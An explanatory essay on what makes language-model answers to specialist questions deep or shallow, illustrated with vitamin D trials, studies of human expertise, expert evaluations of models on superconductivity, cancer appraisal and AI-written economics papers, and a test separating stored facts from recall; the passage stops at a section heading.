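# Why language models give shallow answers in specialist research, and how depth of expertise can be measured

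## What makes an answer deep or shallow?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Scientists, doctors and lawyers now put specialist questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which all run on such models. The replies are often correct and orderly, but like the opening of a textbook chapter, they are of little use to someone who already knows the basics. They tend to leave out the conditions under which a finding holds, the studies that contradict it, and a specialist's view of which studies to believe. Measuring or explaining this shortfall requires a definition of depth, and that definition requires some vocabulary.

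Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large collection of web pages, books, papers and code, and most of what it can state about the world comes from this stage. Post-training shapes how the model answers. Developers train it on good example answers, or reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program confirms are correct, such as the result of a calculation.

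A model can answer from what it learned in training or from documents it is given. Retrieval means finding documents relevant to a question and giving them to the model before it answers. A deep research agent plans, searches and reads repeatedly, then writes a long report with citations.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring, so that different models face the same test. If each question has one right answer, a program can mark the answers. A long answer usually needs a rubric, a list of criteria that are often weighted. For example, a rubric might give two points for naming the dose in a trial. Expert markers are slow and expensive, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores an answer or picks the better of two.

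### Five properties, and one question answered twice

Depth is how far an answer goes into one question. Breadth is how many topics or aspects it covers. Depth has five parts:

- specific claims, precise enough that a reader could look them up and find them false
- stated conditions and exceptions (for whom, at what dose, in which circumstances a finding holds)
- weighed evidence, meaning more trust in some results than in others, with the reason
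- links between results, so that one study changes the reading of another
- a clear statement of what is unsettled, exact enough for a specialist to recognise the open question

Specialists have graded model answers on properties much like these. The list is a working definition, and its parts overlap somewhat, since researchers often weigh two results by linking them.

Medicine supplies a convenient test question: why have trials of vitamin D mostly failed to confirm the benefits seen in observational studies? In an observational study, researchers record people's vitamin D levels and see who falls ill. In a randomised trial, they assign people by chance to a supplement or a dummy pill. Here are two answers, written for comparison, each 144 words long. The generic one:

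> Observational studies and clinical trials often disagree about vitamin D, for several reasons. Observational studies can show that two things occur together, but they cannot prove that one causes the other. People with higher vitamin D levels may be healthier because they exercise more, eat better or spend more time outdoors. Trials avoid this problem by assigning people at random, but they have their own limitations. Participants may start with different levels, the dose or schedule may not suit everyone, and some trials may be too short to detect effects on slow-developing diseases. Vitamin D remains important for bone health, and some groups may benefit from supplements more than others. Scientists need more research to establish who benefits and at what dose. Anyone considering a supplement should speak to a doctor first.

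The specialist one:

> Confounding is the most likely main reason. Heavier people tend to have lower vitamin D levels and more disease, so a low level can accompany illness without causing it. In the VITAL trial, 25,871 older Americans took 2,000 IU of vitamin D or a placebo daily for a median of 5.3 years. Rates of cancer (hazard ratio 0.96, 95% interval 0.88 to 1.06) and major cardiovascular events (0.97, 0.85 to 1.12) barely differed between groups. But participants' vitamin D levels averaged 77 nmol/L at the start and only 12.7% were below 50, so most already had enough. Dosing schedule explains less of the cardiovascular result, since monthly doses of 100,000 IU in New Zealand's ViDA trial did no better than VITAL's daily ones. We still don't know whether treating severe deficiency prevents disease, because ViDA enrolled 91 people below 25 nmol/L and VITAL roughly 500, possibly too few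 to show an effect on uncommon outcomes.

*Vitamin D supplements and prevention of cancer and cardiovascular disease* (Manson, 2019) reports VITAL's size, dose, duration and hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 1 means that both groups fell ill at the same rate. Both confidence intervals include 1, and the one for cancer makes a reduction of more than 12% unlikely. The starting levels, in nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood, come from the *Consensus statement from 2nd International Conference on Controversies in Vitamin D*. The review *Vitamin D and Cardiovascular Disease* describes the ViDA doses and results, and *A Personalized Approach to Vitamin D Supplementation in Cardiovascular Health* gives the counts of severely deficient people, though the VITAL figure is an estimate. Confounding means that a third factor, here body weight, is associated with both the supposed cause and the effect.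 *Effect of Vitamin D3 Supplements on Development of Advanced Cancer*, a later analysis of VITAL, supports the link between body weight and vitamin D: participants with lower vitamin D had a mean body mass index (weight relative to height) of about 29, against about 27 for the rest. The evidence linking excess weight to disease comes from other research.

| Property | Generic answer | Specialist answer |
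|---|---|---|
| Specific claims | Almost none that a reader could check against a trial | Size, dose, duration and two results with their intervals |
| Conditions and exceptions | Levels and doses "may" matter, with no values | A null result in people who mostly had enough |
| Weighed evidence | Every reason on an equal footing | Confounding first, dosing schedule well behind |
| Links between results | None | ViDA set against VITAL to check the dosing explanation |
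| What is unsettled | A call for more research | Severe deficiency, and why these trials cannot decide it |

The generic answer mentions nearly every topic in the specialist one: confounding, starting levels, dose, and schedule. It also mentions the length of the trials, which makes it slightly broader.

A specialist could take the second answer much further, and some would dispute it. *From Routine Supplementation to Targeted Repletion* argues that the large trials mainly tested routine supplements in people who weren't selected for low vitamin D levels, which leaves open whether correcting a documented deficiency would help. According to *Critical Appraisal of Large Vitamin D Randomized Controlled Trials*, about 42% of VITAL's participants already took vitamin D supplements of up to 800 IU a day when they joined, so the placebo group was getting some vitamin D too. So far, both points support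 the deficiency explanation.

Other evidence counts against it. American Family Physician, summarising VITAL for doctors, noted similar results among participants who started with lower levels. *Vitamin D supplementation and prevention of cardiovascular disease and cancer* reports a Finnish trial that also found no benefit, and cites a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) of 21 trials in which neither starting level nor the choice between daily and large occasional doses changed the cardiovascular result. The finding on doses also weakens *Vitamin D and Health Outcomes*, which argues for daily or weekly doses partly on physiological grounds. None of this rules out a benefit in severe deficiency, since the subgroups with "lower" levels contain few people with very low ones. But *The Proposed Vitamin D–Homocysteine Relationship in Cardiometabolic Health* rightly points out that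 a trial full of well-supplied people is no evidence that deficient people would benefit.

In the later VITAL analysis, vitamin D was associated with fewer advanced cancers among people of normal weight (hazard ratio 0.62) but not among people with obesity (1.05). A specialist would want to know whether this difference is biological or due to chance from splitting the data into subgroups. They might reasonably rank the explanations differently from the answer above, and both answers could still be deep.

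### Shallow, wrong, short, simple and vague

Everything in the generic answer is true. When the VITAL results appeared, Barry Kramer, director of cancer prevention at the US National Cancer Institute, made the same central point, that observational studies reveal associations and cannot prove cause. That may be enough for someone wondering whether to buy a supplement. But an answer is shallow if it says little a specialist could use, and a nutrition researcher would have known all of this before asking. Accuracy is separate from depth. If the specialist answer had put VITAL's starting average at 47 nmol/L, it would have been detailed but badly wrong, and so would its whole argument about deficiency.

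Length is a poor guide to depth too. Someone could stretch the generic answer to a thousand words with sections on sunlight, oily fish and bone density, which would make it broader but not deeper. Plain language doesn't make an answer shallow either. A twelve-year-old could understand "Most people in the trial had enough vitamin D already", yet it includes a condition that the generic answer lacks.

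Vagueness, which means making many general claims in place of fewer specific ones, is closer to shallowness and accounts for most of what is wrong with the generic answer. But an answer can be shallow without being vague. A list of exact hazard ratios from ten trials, with no indication of which trials are relevant to the question, would score well on the first property and poorly on the other four.

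Depth is a property of the answer and is separate from how difficult the question is. Few people could say from memory what hazard ratio VITAL found for colorectal cancer, but the full answer is one number, 1.09. The question of why trials and observational studies disagree is easy to answer passably, but there is almost no limit to how deep a good answer could go.

### What the study of human expertise adds

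Psychologists were studying how experts differ from people who have only taken a course in a subject long before language models existed. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced physics PhD students (the experts) and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics (the novices). Everyone sorted the problems by how they would solve them, without using pencil and paper. Both sets of people made about the same number of groups (8.4 and 8.6 on average), though the experts took 18 minutes and the novices 12. Novices grouped problems that involved the same objects, giving explanations such as "rotational things", while experts grouped problems that the same physical law solves, even when the objects and equations looked very different.

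To test this interpretation, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 new problems that varied the objects and the physical laws separately. Two were worded like energy problems but were solved using conservation of momentum, and a novice classified both as energy problems.

A third study is the most useful for judging answers, though it involved only two experts and two novices. Each had three minutes to say everything they could about a type of problem. Asked about inclined planes, one novice talked about the angle, the block, its mass and height, the friction and a possible pulley, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end, without saying how to use it. This answer was accurate and detailed, but it would not have helped anyone solve a problem. An expert began with the two laws that might apply and the conditions for using each, and only then went through the surface details the novice had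 listed.

Later studies found a less clear difference between experts and novices. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that surface similarity misled experts as well, and that novices could use principles even though they relied mainly on surface features. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh repeated the sorting task in three introductory classes and got results that contrast with those of the original study. Sorting problems by principle is therefore not enough to show expertise. A test of depth should still borrow from the design of the problems by including questions whose wording points towards the wrong principle. It should also give credit for saying when a principle applies, not only for naming it. For example, a question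 about vitamin D might describe a trial as a study of deficiency but give starting levels that show most participants were not deficient.

In sociology, *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) distinguishes interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting technical conversation with members of a field, from contributory expertise, which is enough to add to the field's science. Formal qualifications are a poor guide to contributory expertise. The paper's main example is a group of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from Chernobyl reached the hills there. The farmers knew things about sheep and rainwater on those hills that mattered for limiting the contamination, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. A marker who rewarded academic polish would have missed the farmers' expertise.

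Harry Collins, one of the two sociologists, was the test case for the opposite combination. He had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time, and could discuss their work but could not do its calculations. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two tests. In the earlier one, he and a physicist each answered seven technical questions, and nine other physicists tried to tell which was which. Seven could not tell, and two mistook Collins for the physicist. In the later test, he and several other groups answered eight new questions, and markers gave each set of answers a score out of 32 without knowing who had written it.

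| Who answered | Average score from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Average score from 2 social scientists new to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The gravitational-wave physicists were deep experts, people who work on the exact question asked. The astronomers, from the same department, were near experts, trained in the same wider field. The physicists scored 27 and the astronomers 19, which was little better than the social scientists. That gap is large for people in the same department, though the samples were tiny and Collins was both the subject and the organiser. Social scientists new to the subject barely noticed the difference, giving the same two groups 19 and 17. Two others who knew Collins's work noticed part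 of it and gave 27 and 23.

When Collins was asked why anyone would build a detector underground, he was sure that he had it right and the physicists had it wrong. His explanation was that wind changes the density of the air near the mirrors. Physicists had accepted that view a decade earlier, when he was closer to the field, but had since concluded that small ripples in the ground mattered far more. Because an outdated answer can still be specific and confident, a test of depth needs some questions on which expert opinion has recently changed.

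In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) conjecture that someone with interactional expertise alone could, in principle, match a full contributor in any test that involves only language. If they are right, no set of written answers can prove that the writer could do the research. They admit that the conjecture is hard to test, and Collins's own success came under favourable rules. *Expertise Revisited I* reports that the organisers banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove giveaways of style. A fuller test would include mathematics and tasks in which the person or model has to produce a result.

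The same paper contains a harder test of understanding, taken from an argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, then director of the LIGO gravitational-wave project. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the required level, so the extra length of the 4-kilometre detectors would do the rest. Collins printed this and challenged readers who had followed the explanation to work out what he should say next. He had asked whether the prototype used power recycling, which the big detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that power recycling could add new noise, though he considered this a technical problem, not a fundamental one. Many people can follow the explanation but could not come up with that question, so a test of depth should require the next step in the argument as well as a first answer.

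Some of what specialists know is never written down. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that language models, which learn from written text, are therefore unreliable where specialists are still forming knowledge in conversation. One of their cases is a 1996 paper in which the physicist Joe Weber claimed a link between gamma-ray bursts and gravitational waves he believed he had detected. Collins asked around the field and found that nobody else had read it, because Weber's credibility had fallen so low. Yet the paper looked respectable, and nearly twenty years later it still passed a preprint server's automatic screening. Collins and Thorne's evidence that models depend on the written record is less decisive. ChatGPT failed an altered version of a well-known probability puzzle in 2023, and models solved it a year or so later. They credit the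 text people had written about the puzzle in the meantime, but better reasoning would have produced the same improvement. Their argument about unwritten judgement does not depend on that example, and it bears directly on the third property of depth, the ability to weigh evidence. A test of that ability should include respectable-looking papers that specialists have quietly stopped believing.

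## How far do model answers fall short of specialists' answers?

High-temperature superconductivity suits that kind of test because its literature goes back nearly forty years and specialists no longer believe all of it. Superconductors carry electric current without resistance, and most need extreme cold. In 1986 physicists found that certain copper-based ceramics, the cuprates, superconduct at much higher temperatures, and they still disagree about why. *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya et al., 2025) tested six AI systems on the subject with help from a panel of 12 experts.

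The panel wrote 67 questions, some with an agreed answer and others on which the field is divided. Guo and colleagues also assembled a library of 1,726 papers that reported experiments, drawn from the papers cited in 15 expert-recommended review articles and from 28 recent papers. Four of the systems (ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) answered from their training and the web. NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents a user uploads, used the library instead, as did a retrieval system that the team built to show figures as well as text.

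Nine experts graded the written answers without knowing which system had produced them. They scored each answer 0 (bad), 1 (ok) or 2 (good) on each of four criteria: balance between competing views, completeness, brevity, and support from experiments. All the answers date from early December 2024, so the grades apply to models that are now two years old.

NotebookLM beat all four web-searching systems on balance, completeness and evidence, and every difference was statistically significant (p below 0.04). These results only partly support Guo and colleagues' conclusion that curated papers improve answers. The custom system had the same library but did no better than the web-searching systems on completeness, and the p-values imply that it scored below three of them on evidence. The team attributes this to the custom system's simple text retriever. The team had also helped NotebookLM by telling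 it to write for a reader with a physics PhD and to summarise the major competing views, and the experts graded answers partly on balance between views.

### Ten lines of evidence

One question shows what the grades mean in practice. It asked for the evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a composition at which the material would change from one phase to another even at absolute zero. The panel expected ten lines of evidence. Here is that list against the full answers from the two systems that used the library:

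| Evidence the panel expected | NotebookLM | Custom system |
|---|---|---|
| Peak in specific heat at low temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Resistance proportional to temperature, down to low temperatures | Yes | Yes |
| Jump in the number of charge carriers, from Hall measurements | Partly: a change in the Hall coefficient, without the jump | Partly: the same, for one class of cuprates |
| Peak in the Hall number near absolute zero | No | No |
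| Diverging electron mass, from quantum oscillations | No | No, though it infers heavier electrons from specific heat |
| Fermi arcs growing into a full Fermi surface | No, though it mentions photoemission data | No |
| Responses that depend on frequency divided by temperature | No | No |
| Correlation lengths from X-ray diffraction | No | No |
| Kinks in ultrasound measurements | No | No |
| Large thermopower at low temperature | No | No |

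Each answer gave two of the ten clearly and touched on a third. Neither was shallow in the way the generic vitamin D answer was, though, because both had specific claims, conditions, and a fair account of what is unsettled. NotebookLM's answer covered three rival views and cited a study in which charge order, one of the competing phases, ended at a doping level of 0.16, clearly below the 0.19 at which another phase ended. That would mean at least two critical points. The custom system's answer included the caveat that the case is weaker for one class of cuprates, where an expected magnetic signature is absent.

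Two or three out of ten also makes the shortfall look larger than it is. The question asked for a concise answer, and a physicist who followed that instruction would have left things out too. The list pools the knowledge of a panel, and no individual expert's answer went through the same blind grading. The result measures the gap between a model's answer and everything a group of specialists would like to see, which is larger than the gap between a model's answer and one specialist's.

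### Matching words, old claims and missed points

The systems passed over key papers in the library because those papers didn't mention quantum critical points by name, which is more worrying than the number of omissions. A physicist knows that a kink in an ultrasound measurement bears on the question even if the paper never uses the term. The novices in Chi and colleagues' experiment made a similar mistake when they sorted physics problems by the objects in them. The systems missed lines of evidence because they didn't connect the results, which is a lack of depth rather than breadth.

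The second recurring fault was citing claims that later work had overturned. Electrons in a superconductor form pairs, and physicists long argued over the symmetry of those pairs. NotebookLM correctly reported that most evidence favours one type, called d-wave, but for one class of cuprates it cited early evidence for the rival type, s-wave. It added that other evidence pointed to d-wave, so Guo and colleagues are slightly harsh in describing this as a failure to acknowledge later work. However, it presented the two as competing views, even though papers in its own library had revised the earlier one. The same answer also attributed a finding about pairing symmetry to neutron scattering, which cannot measure that symmetry.

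The experts also concluded that the systems could not tell central theoretical frameworks from peripheral ideas, and that they mixed speculation with consensus in an authoritative tone. Systems that searched the web often cited popular articles and unreviewed preprints. NotebookLM sometimes listed more viewpoints than the subject deserved. The evidence for these faults is weaker than for the first two, since it consists of the panel's impressions, without counts. The panel also found the systems surprisingly competent, and all six systems gave a satisfactory number when asked at what doping level a particular transition occurs. Several experts got better answers by asking follow-up questions, which the grading did not cover.

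Scientists had similar complaints about answers to questions on their own papers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), two experts wrote 68 questions about nine of their papers on aircraft noise and materials testing. The team sorted the faults in the answers into seven categories: incorrect answers, invented content, incomplete answers, misread questions, poor synthesis, formatting problems and system failures. Ten more scientists, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, then each wrote twelve questions about three of their papers. They spent two hours thinking aloud over the answers, first without a checklist of errors and then with one.

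Before they saw the checklist, all ten had found a misinterpretation of their work. Four other faults were each reported by eight of the ten: missing the main point, lacking detail, discussing several papers in turn without connecting them, and wordiness.

Some of the examples closely match the properties of depth. When an expert asked how engineers had tested a set of microphones, the system named the right four kinds of measurement. But it omitted the calibration frequency, sound pressure, equipment and test environment, and the experts considered the description inaccurate without them. When asked about the main limitations of a modelling method, the system discussed computational demands in general but missed the exponential growth in combinations that causes them. A scientist who asked how a type of lens-like device is made got an account of its properties instead, and remarked that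 none of it was wrong but that it didn't answer the question.

All of these answers came from Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model from 2023, which saw only about 60 sentences retrieved from the papers. Those sentences may have left out some of the main points. The study is therefore good evidence of how answers can be shallow, but we can learn little from it about current models. It also reports how many scientists noticed each fault, not how many answers contained it, so it gives no error rate.

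Its finding that scientists can miss a good deal when they first read answers about their own papers depends less on the model. Only one of the ten scientists noticed invented citation details unprompted, but at least five did with the checklist.

### Whole papers in economics

Writing a research paper takes more than answering a question, and economists can now compare a large collection of AI-written papers with human ones. David Yanagizawa-Drott's group at the University of Zurich runs Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), which had released 912 papers by April 2026. According to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, generates a policy question, downloads real data, runs the analysis and drafts the paper. Other companies' models help review it.

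Each AI-generated paper enters a tournament against published research. *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (Big Muddy Blog, 2026) explains that a language model compares two papers without knowing which one is AI-generated, and that the project swaps their order to cancel any preference for the first. In February 2026 the project's home page reported that its papers won 3.5% of matches against human ones. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) reports that by April the human papers were winning 82.9% of matches, so the AI papers won at most about 17%. The judge changed between those dates from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so it isn't clear how much the papers improved.

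Li had the same kind of Gemini model score all 912 papers, and 41 papers from two leading journals, on six qualities using a scale of 1 to 5. The AI papers came close to the journal papers on writing (4.58 against 4.88). They were furthest behind on explaining why an effect occurs and where else it would hold (3.32 against 4.20), which is the quality nearest to depth. The gap was not significant on robustness, meaning checks that a result survives different assumptions (3.91 against 3.98).

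Li's main claim is that weaker ideas account for about 71% of the difference between AI and human papers, and weaker execution for the rest. That figure deserves little weight. It is the standardised gap in idea scores divided by the sum of the idea and execution gaps, and the models that scored the ideas were trained mainly on publication decisions in management research. Execution scores also predicted a paper's place in the tournament better than idea scores did.

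Su (2026), in *AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？* (roughly, "AI as a research partner: are you really comfortable with that?"), quotes an unnamed specialist in Chinese economic policy who had looked through nearly all of some 200 Zurich papers and was less impressed by the robustness checks. The specialist thought very few of the topics were worth pursuing, put most of the papers at the level of a new graduate student, and would have rejected them.

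Their main example was difference-in-differences, which 74% of the AI papers in Li's sample use, compared with 24% of the human papers. This method compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that did not. The comparison is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the policy, so a mature paper tests that assumption, varies it, and checks whether the policy affected some places more than others. The Zurich papers often omitted these steps or included them only as a formality.

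The two verdicts are easier to reconcile if the checks are often a formality. A small model with a scoring guide can detect that a paper contains a table of alternative specifications, but recognising that none of them addresses the most likely objection takes more judgement. In that case, the economist's verdict is more reliable. But the economist is one anonymous reader, who knew that the papers were AI-written and gave no counts.

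The project's own error checks also suggest that its papers fall short of specialists' work. According to The Economist, as quoted in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026), Yanagizawa-Drott and Olaf Willner ran an AI verifier on 1,000 of the papers. It found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842, sometimes one that invalidated the main result. A separate check of 100 papers from the top five economics journals found a grave error in one in ten. The two rates are not directly comparable because a human reviewed the serious errors only in the journal papers. Some of the 842 papers could have been flagged wrongly, though a great many would have to be for the rates to match.

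Zampa (2026) found that the AI papers scored better on topics with a large existing literature, while the quality of human papers did not depend on the size of the literature. An AI referee again did the grading, but the result fits the idea that models do best where others have already worked out how to study a question.

Model judges sometimes prefer AI work to human work. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) describes an experiment by Serafin Grundl in which three AI reviewers ranked human researchers' code and write-ups below those of all three AI agents. All three reviewers gave the same ranking. One difference is that the Zurich papers had to compete with work that editors of leading journals had already accepted.

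### Where models kept pace with experts

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports much closer agreement between models and specialists in cancer microbiology. Researchers at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa chose 24 papers bearing on whether a virus similar to one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. Three specialists from a group of seven appraised each paper with a detailed questionnaire that typically took over two hours. In November 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller model from each developer filled in the same questionnaire.

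The researchers reasoned that if a model answers like a specialist, adding its answers to those of the three humans should leave agreement unchanged. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano passed that test overall, and they raised agreement on multiple-choice questions. Both Gemini models lowered agreement, mostly because their scores were too high. For example, they gave 8 and 10 out of 10 on criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer to a paper that only correlated mouse numbers with breast cancer rates.

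On 75 free-text questions, all four models' answers overlapped with the specialists' answers as much as the specialists' answers overlapped with one another. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented nothing in these answers. On 62 of the 75 questions, GPT-5 added points that the paper supported but the specialists had left out, and some of the models' additions were important.

This is good evidence that a 2025 model could do much of the routine work of appraisal, but weaker evidence of depth. GPT-5 itself scored the overlap, and longer answers gave the models more chances to mention something a specialist had mentioned. The specialists also overlapped least with each other on the two questions about methods and limitations, which require the most judgement, so their level of agreement was easiest to match there. On limitations, the models were less likely than the specialists to point out possible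 errors or missing information, and they tended to repeat much the same list from paper to paper. Such a list can overlap fairly well with three experts' answers and still give them little information about the particular paper.

The models were also poor at noticing when a paper contradicted itself. A human evaluator had found contradictions in 13 places. GPT-5 found one of these when it read the whole papers, plus five that the evaluator had missed. When the researchers gave it only the relevant passages, it found 12 of the 13. They attribute the difference to the length of the papers, but they had also shown the model where to look, and finding the relevant passages is much of a reviewer's job.

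The economist Alexis Akira Toda ran into the same difficulty when he tested models on four published theory papers that he knew contained errors. According to Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), ChatGPT Pro occasionally built counterexamples and corrected proofs, but no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports an experiment with 288 researchers and older versions of ChatGPT. Teams that let ChatGPT lead found fewer errors than the other teams and proposed weaker robustness checks.

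Models do much better when they can find an error by rerunning a calculation. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) gave a model the published data and code behind 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices, and in 923 cases it extended the analysis in a way that suited the article's aims. Few human reviewers would have time to attempt this. But the original economists had already chosen the question, the data and the method.

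Experts have also preferred model-written answers to human ones. OpenScholar, a system that Akari Asai and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches millions of scientific papers before answering a question about the literature. Experts preferred its answers to those written by other experts 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o, and 51% of the time when it ran on a much smaller model. They preferred GPT-4o's answers only 32% of the time when it ran without OpenScholar's search. The preferred answers were much longer than the human-written ones, so experts may have preferred them partly because they covered more.

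### Why the results differ

| Test | Model answers from | Task and sources | How judges scored it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductivity | December 2024 | Open questions about a whole field; web or 1,726 chosen papers | Experts graded quality, including completeness | Well short of the panel's standard |
| Scientists' own papers | A 2023 model | Questions about one to three papers; retrieved sentences | Authors looked for faults | Faults of several kinds |
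| Zurich economics papers | 2026 | A whole paper, from choice of question to conclusion | A model compared them with published papers | Humans won about 83% |
| Cancer microbiology | November 2025 | A detailed questionnaire; one full paper at a time | Overlap with three specialists | GPT-5 matched the specialists |
| OpenScholar | 2024 | Questions about the literature; search of millions of papers | Experts chose between two answers | Up to 70% preferred the model |

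Model age doesn't explain the pattern. OpenScholar's answers are about as old as the superconductivity ones, and the Zurich papers did badly even though they are newer than the cancer appraisals, which did well. Newer models are surely better at any given task, but the tasks in these studies were very different.

How well models did seems to depend mostly on the task. They did well when someone had already chosen the paper and divided the work into specific questions. They did worse when they had to decide what was relevant, as a physicist does when including an ultrasound experiment in an answer about critical points. The clearest evidence is that GPT-5 found one contradiction when it had to search for the right passage, and 12 from the same set when the only change was that it no longer had to search.

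Good sources help, as OpenScholar's lead over plain GPT-4o suggests. But the custom superconductivity system had excellent sources and gained little from them.

The results differ partly because the judges had different tasks. A panel with a list of ten points will notice every omission, while a reader choosing between two answers may just prefer the fuller one. The cancer study would have looked less favourable under the panel's approach. In 67 of the 75 answers, GPT-5 left out something that at least one of the three specialists had included. Each specialist would have left things out too, because they often picked different points. The cancer and superconductivity results are therefore closer than they first appear, because models can resemble an individual expert while falling well short of what a group of experts knows.

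Guo and colleagues did not grade newer models because grading takes so much of the experts' time, though some panel members noticed that later versions handled text better. Anyone could count in a few minutes how many of the ten lines of evidence a model from late 2026 gives. The panel would have to meet again to judge whether the model weighs them as a specialist would.

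## Does the model lack the knowledge, or fail to bring it out?

NotebookLM left out lines of evidence on critical points even though the papers were in its library. When a model answers from memory, an omission is harder to explain because nobody can look up what the model has stored. The model may never have stored the fact in training, may have stored it but be unable to recall it in response to that question, or may be able to state it but have left it out.

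The remedy depends on why a detail is missing from the answer. A model that never stored the results of the VITAL trial needs a search or more training data. One that stored them but can't recall them may need time to reason, or a question closer to the text it learned from. If the model can give the hazard ratio for cancer on request, these remedies wouldn't help much, because the problem is in choosing what to include. A correct reply to a direct question about the missing detail rules out missing knowledge, but a wrong one doesn't show whether the model never stored the detail or can't retrieve it.

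### Completing a page, then answering questions

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) test both whether a model has stored a fact (encoding) and whether it can recall it. Their test, WikiProfile, uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and they ran it on 13 models from Google and OpenAI. Each fact links two things. For example, one fact is that three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

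In the encoding test, the model must continue the opening of the Wikipedia article, which is cut off just after "along with bassist". The model practised this task in pretraining and has very probably seen this text. Because a model trained for conversation might continue the sentence in some other sensible way, a second version gives the same passage and then asks for the bassist's name. Calderon and colleagues switched off thinking, the intermediate reasoning that many models write before they answer, so that a model could not work out the name from other facts.

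In the knowledge test, the model answers four questions without the passage. Two ask for the bassist's name, one in wording close to Wikipedia's and one more casually. The other two go in reverse, asking which band Paterson formed with three people from Friends Again.

Every model answered every question eight times, and another model marked the replies. A question's grade is the number of correct replies divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out partial answers and refusals. For example, three correct replies, one incorrect reply and four refusals give a grade of 0.75. A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5. It *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions, and *knows* a fact only if it passes all four knowledge questions.

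The two rules differ because one tests whether a model has stored a fact and the other tests whether it can recall that fact reliably. The passage does not contain the bassist's name, and the team had removed facts that were easy to guess, so a model that supplies the name even once has almost certainly stored it. Failing the other version is only weak evidence that it hasn't. But someone who relies on a model may ask from either direction and in any wording, so a fact the model recalls for only one phrasing isn't much use to them.

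Combining the two tests, with and without thinking, gives five profiles:

| Profile | Encodes the fact? | Knows it without thinking? | Knows it with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25–33% of them without thinking, and 11–12% even with it. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall without it, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This difference suggests that thinking mostly helps models retrieve stored facts, and helps them less with deducing answers. Models trained to think also gave more consistent answers across the eight attempts, which would not happen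 if thinking only made their guesses more varied.

Rare facts (those from the least-visited fifth of the pages) were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of them, compared with 99.5% of popular facts (those from the most-visited fifth). It directly recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking raised those figures by 20.1 and 11.3 points, so the gap narrowed but did not close.

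Larger models store more but do not necessarily recall better. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to 23% in the one with 27 billion, but the larger model failed to recall many of the newly stored facts.

Some of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the scoring rules. A model gets two chances to show that it has stored a fact, but must pass all four questions to count as knowing it. If it passed each question 93% of the time, independently, it would still fail on a quarter of the facts. Real failures cluster on the same facts more than this assumes, but many are only partial. In the larger models, 40–50% of the facts that counted as unknown did so only because the model failed the reverse questions. For example, it could name a band's bassist but couldn't name the band when given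 the bassist. When it could choose from four options, it did about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones, which shows that it had stored the link both ways.

Reverse failures, where a model learns a link in one direction but fails to recall it in the other, may matter a good deal for specialist answers. A paper on ultrasound reports a kink at a certain composition and mentions what this implies for critical points. Someone who asks for evidence of critical points needs the model to recall the ultrasound result from its implication. If recall depends on the order in which the two ideas appeared in training, the model could have learned the result and still leave it out.

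### From Wikipedia to the research literature

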